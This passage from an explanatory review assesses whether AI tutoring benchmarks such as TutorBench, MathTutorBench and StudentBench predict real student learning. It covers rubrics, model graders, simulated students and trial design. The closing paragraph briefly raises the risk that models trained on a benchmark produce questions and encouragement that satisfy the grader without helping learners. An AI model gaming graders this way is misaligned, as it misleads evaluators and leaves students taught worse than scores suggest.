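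Other researchers have kept the model the same and changed the teaching. Bastani's two tutors both used GPT-4, and only the plain one clearly lowered exam grades. In a trial from the Stanford review, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 770 Taiwanese high school students the same GPT-4o tutor for a five-month programming course. Students whose practice problems adapted to how they were working scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam than those who got the problems in a fixed order. But Fütterer and colleagues (2026) added prompts about learning strategies to a GPT-4o chatbot and found no significant improvement in what 241 German pupils learned.

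The trials weren't equally sensitive, so they don't show that teaching design matters more than the choice of model. On the StudentBench tests, an effect as large as Chung's would be about 3 points. The margin of error for comparing two AI tutors is about 3.3 points, so StudentBench could easily have missed a 3-point difference between two models. Detecting it reliably would take about 400 students per model, and StudentBench had about 160. A better test would use a harder subject, compare a few models with very different scores, give them the same teaching instructions, and include a group with only a textbook and exercises. It would also test the students again at the end of the term.

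## Can a benchmark measure how well a model teaches?

Developers would like a benchmark that shows how well a new model teaches before any student uses it. An answer key can only show whether the model's explanation is right. A teaching benchmark also has to score whether the model finds the learner's mistake, chooses a useful hint, leaves some of the work to the learner and fits the explanation to what the learner knows.

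### One exchange, marked twice

Suppose the student with the credit card data sees the income coefficient change from +6.05 to −7.66 and concludes that high earners owe less than low earners. The student asks an AI tutor for a hint. In reply A, the tutor explains that −7.66 comes from comparing people with the same credit limit, and that high earners tend to have higher limits and owe more overall. In reply B, the tutor asks the student to imagine two people with the same limit but different incomes, and to work out what a coefficient of −7.66 means for them.

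An answer key gives Reply A full marks and Reply B none, because B contains no explanation. A rubric, or list of marking criteria, for teaching could look like this:

| Criterion (invented) | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the student's misreading of −7.66 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Gives the student a next step to try | 5 | no | yes |
| Says what the student got right | 1 | no | no |
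| Uses only terms the student knows | 1 | yes | yes |
| Gives the whole explanation away | −5 | yes | no |

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weights: 5 points for critical criteria, 1 for the others and −5 for serious faults. The score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total, which is 12 here. Reply A gets (5 + 1 − 5) / 12, or 8%, and Reply B gets (5 + 5 + 1) / 12, or 92%.

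Half of the difference comes from the last criterion, and whoever writes the rubric decides whether to include it. The trials with students didn't settle whether a tutor should withhold the answer. A teaching score therefore depends on the rubric writer's theory of good teaching, which may be wrong.

### Marking a single reply

Scale AI's TutorBench has 1,490 examples in six science and mathematics subjects at high school level. In each one, a student has asked about part of an explanation, handed in a wrong solution or got stuck partway through a problem, and the model writes one reply. More than half include a picture, such as a photo of handwritten work. Subject experts wrote 15,220 criteria, between 3 and 39 per example, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether a reply meets each one.

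To check this grader, Srinivasa and colleagues had three experts rate the replies to 250 examples. The grader agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with each other (average agreement was 0.78 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect). But each rating is only a pass or a fail, so even careless raters would often agree.

Gemini 2.5 Pro (55.7%) and GPT-5 (55.3%) scored highest of the 2025 models tested, and the difference between them is smaller than the margin of error. Models did worst on criteria that required an example or analogy, meeting only 32.8% of them. The totals are low partly because Srinivasa and colleagues kept only test examples on which at least three of five leading models scored below 50%, so the best model's 55.7% doesn't measure how well it handles ordinary tutoring questions.

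The result for ChatGPT's study mode shows a problem with marking single replies. OpenAI wrote the instructions for study mode with teachers, yet study mode scored 46.9%, about eight points below plain GPT-5. It often gave part of an explanation and ended with a question to the student, so it missed criteria that it might have met in its next message. This explains only part of the gap, because its complete replies also met fewer criteria, and in one case it told a student that a wrong solution was sound.

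Judging whole conversations avoids this problem. For *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), educators read complete tutoring conversations and rated them on 25 statements, including one about whether the tutor guides students to discover their own mistakes. But this method requires recruiting educators again for every new model.

### Solving problems and teaching them

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities in the same models. Two of its seven tasks, solving word problems and breaking them into guiding questions, concern mathematics itself. Three concern the student's work: judging whether a solution is correct, locating the first mistake and reaching the right answer despite that mistake. In the last two, the model writes the tutor's next message, with either a short prompt or one that lists good teaching behaviours.

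Answer keys or reference texts are enough to mark the first five tasks. To grade the tutor's messages, Macina and colleagues trained a small model to rank replies that guide the student above replies that reveal the solution. They tested it on 482 pairs of replies to real students, each with one reply by a novice tutor and one by an expert. It ranked the expert's reply higher in 84% of the pairs. General-purpose models acting as graders did so in less than 70%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

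The table shows six of the eight models. The last two columns give the share of cases in which the grader preferred the model's message to a human teacher's.

| Model | Problems solved | First mistake located | Preferred to the teacher | Preferred in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 57% | 64% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 56% | 63% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 37% | 50% | 46% |
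| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 47% | 6% | 5% |
| SocraticLM 7B | 73% | 39% | 39% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 41% | 64% | 45% |

Macina and colleagues conclude that skill at solving problems doesn't automatically make a model a good teacher, and that the two skills seem to trade off against each other. Their figures support the first conclusion better than the second. Across all eight models, the correlation between problems solved and preferred messages is −0.06. It rises to +0.33 without Qwen2.5-Math, but eight models are too few to establish either figure. LearnLM, the teaching model from the British trial, did best or joint best in all four columns.

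The best evidence for a trade-off is SocraticLM, a version of Qwen2.5-Math further trained as a tutor. The grader preferred its messages far more often than the original's, but SocraticLM solved fewer problems and became much worse at judging whether a student's solution was correct. This particular training may have caused the decline, since LearnLM shows that a model can be good at both tutoring and solving problems.

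Some of the low teaching scores were due to under-elicitation. GPT-4o's share of preferred messages rose from 50% to 82% when the prompt listed good teaching behaviours. The smallest Llama model's result raises doubts about the grader. This model got 40% of the problems wrong, yet the grader preferred its messages to the teachers' as often as it preferred LearnLM's. The grader may respond more to the form of a message, such as whether it asks a question, than to whether the question helps the student.

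Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on school mathematics and found that they excelled at tasks with checkable solutions but struggled to apply teaching principles. Further training on tutoring material substantially improved the teaching scores. This suggests that models can learn the behaviours that score well on these benchmarks, which is useful only if those behaviours help students.

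### What teachers know and can't explain

A benchmark can also test what a model knows about teaching. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) uses questions from teachers' professional exams. *Application-Driven Pedagogical Knowledge Optimization of Open-Source LLMs* (2026) describes the benchmark's main set as 920 multiple-choice questions scored by an answer key, so marking needs no human judgement. Trainee teachers would probably get about 50%, an estimate based on the overall exam results of more than 25,000 teachers because nobody has published their results on individual questions.

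Such a test has the same weakness as a medical licensing exam. A model may answer correctly that a teacher should check a student's understanding first, but write out the whole solution when a student asks for help. Experienced teachers, by contrast, may respond well to a mistake without being able to fully explain how they chose the response.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to capture this unspoken knowledge. They gave GPT-4o 320 short extracts from real maths tutoring, each with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert's better one, and asked it to describe how the experts think. They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths, gave them different guidance and asked each person to respond to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring.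 The table shows how far these novices' average score was below the experts'.

| Guidance for the novices | Gap to the experts, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without the extracts | 0.48 |
| Based on interviews with expert tutors | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the extracts | −0.09 |

With GPT-4o's guidance from the extracts, novices scored about as high as the experts and significantly higher than novices with the guidance from interviews. That second lead came from higher scores for caring, and the difference in usefulness wasn't significant. One step in GPT-4o's guidance was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies from novices who had that guidance opened with something like "Good try", which is easy to teach and easy for a grader to notice.

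Cho and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of eight people who had tutored maths. The rank correlation was 0.79 for caring but 0.54 for usefulness, so GPT-4o was less reliable on the quality that probably matters more for learning. The results were similar when Grok, another company's model, did the grading. The experiment shows that novices can learn to write replies that score well, but not whether pupils would learn more from those replies, because no pupil read them.

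### Simulated students

Some developers test tutors in whole conversations with a second model that plays the student. *DeepTutor* (2026) describes a benchmark called TutorBench, separate from Scale AI's benchmark of the same name, in which each simulated student has a profile of topics they know well, partly or not at all.

The main difficulty is that the model playing the student usually knows the subject. In the regression example, it may act confused and then "understand" at the first hint, or mention credit limits before the tutor has. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) lists these faults among the hazards of simulated students. Another hazard is circularity, because if similar models play the student and mark the tutor, both may favour the same style of teaching. Teachers who examined simulated students have also noticed unrealistic attentiveness, language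 and emotion.

A simulated student can sound real and still be a poor test of teaching. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025), experts compared a simulated student's reply with an actual student's reply to the same tutor message. They picked the simulated reply as the real one 41.7% of the time and the actual student's reply 42.1% of the time. This shows that the simulated replies were plausible, but not that the simulated student would make the same mistakes as a real one or learn from the same hints.

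*StudentSim* (2026) measures these two things separately. In chess, a general model told to play a student responded well to teaching but poorly matched how real players behave. Older models built from players' records matched real play well but responded poorly to teaching, because they can't take in a tutor's explanation. The paper's own simulator, trained for both purposes, did best on both in chess, language learning and mathematics. Even so, a simulated student's answers at the end of a conversation aren't evidence of what a real student would remember a week later. The simulation also leaves out much of what affects memory, such as whether the student gets bored, gives up or practises in between.

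### Does a higher score go with more learning?

Few researchers have checked whether any of these scores predict learning. Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 studies of AI tutoring published up to August 2026. Of these, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, 10 measured learning in people, and only one tested whether students could still use what they had learned later or apply it to new material. Many of the studies never set out to measure learning, but this still leaves very little evidence for validating a benchmark.

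StudentBench comes closest to measuring how well a model teaches, because it has both teaching scores and learning gains for the same AI tutors. Northcutt and colleagues had 51 expert tutors compare pairs of lesson plans and practice problems without knowing which model had written them. The experts' preferences clearly separated most of the models, and Anthropic's Opus models did particularly well. But students' gains over an hour did not differ detectably between the AI tutors.

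Northcutt and colleagues also searched the transcripts for six teaching behaviours from the research literature, such as asking for an explanation or inviting the student to try a problem early. In their published figures for the 12 AI tutors, the average share of these behaviours in a tutor's sessions has almost no rank correlation with its students' average gain (−0.01). Claude Opus 5 had the highest share and came tenth in learning gains. Human tutors had the lowest share, 61% on average, yet their students gained more than those of nine of the AI tutors. However, the human tutors taught by voice, and the search used simple rules for typed text, which may not work well on speech.

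This is weak evidence against teaching scores, because the trial could easily have missed a real relationship. Suppose the tutors' true average gains have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each measured average has a standard error of 1.2 points. A benchmark whose true correlation with learning is 0.7 would then show a correlation of about 0.45 (0.7 × √(1 / (1 + 1.2²))). With 12 tutors, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The students also took the final test straight after the session, so the trial didn't measure how much they retained.

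In mathematics, when the experts preferred a model's practice problems, students also disputed the answers to those problems less often. Expert review may therefore help find faulty teaching material, even if it can't predict which tutor's students will learn most.

### A trial that could validate a benchmark

A better trial would create large differences in the teaching score. Researchers could take one model that solves nearly every problem in a statistics course and one that often makes mistakes, and set up each as two tutors, one with plain instructions and one with detailed teaching instructions. GPT-4o's rise from 50% to 82% suggests that instructions alone can change a teaching score a lot. They would run the benchmark on all four tutors and publish the scores before any student took part.

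They would then randomly assign students to the four tutors or to a fifth group with a textbook and exercises, and test everyone without help on new problems at the end of the term. If scores vary as much as in StudentBench, 200 students per group would be enough to reliably detect a three-point effect of the teaching instructions. That comparison combines both models, so it has 400 students on each side. The five groups would need 1,000 students in total, plus extra to cover dropouts.

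If students learned more from the tutors with higher teaching scores, whichever model they used, the benchmark would be measuring something useful. If learning depended only on which model solved more problems, marking the models' answers against an ordinary answer key would predict it just as well. The researchers should also mark the students' conversations with the benchmark's rubric. This would help to answer two questions that *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) separates: whether an instruction changes the help that students receive, and whether the change improves learning. A tutor could score well on the benchmark but teach differently in a long chat, or teach as intended without helping the students learn.

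One such trial would show whether raising the score can improve learning, but a benchmark for ranking models would need similar evidence from many more tutors. The result could also go out of date, because models trained to do well on a benchmark may learn to produce questions and encouragement that satisfy the grader without helping learners. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the trial with models trained after the benchmark came into wide use.
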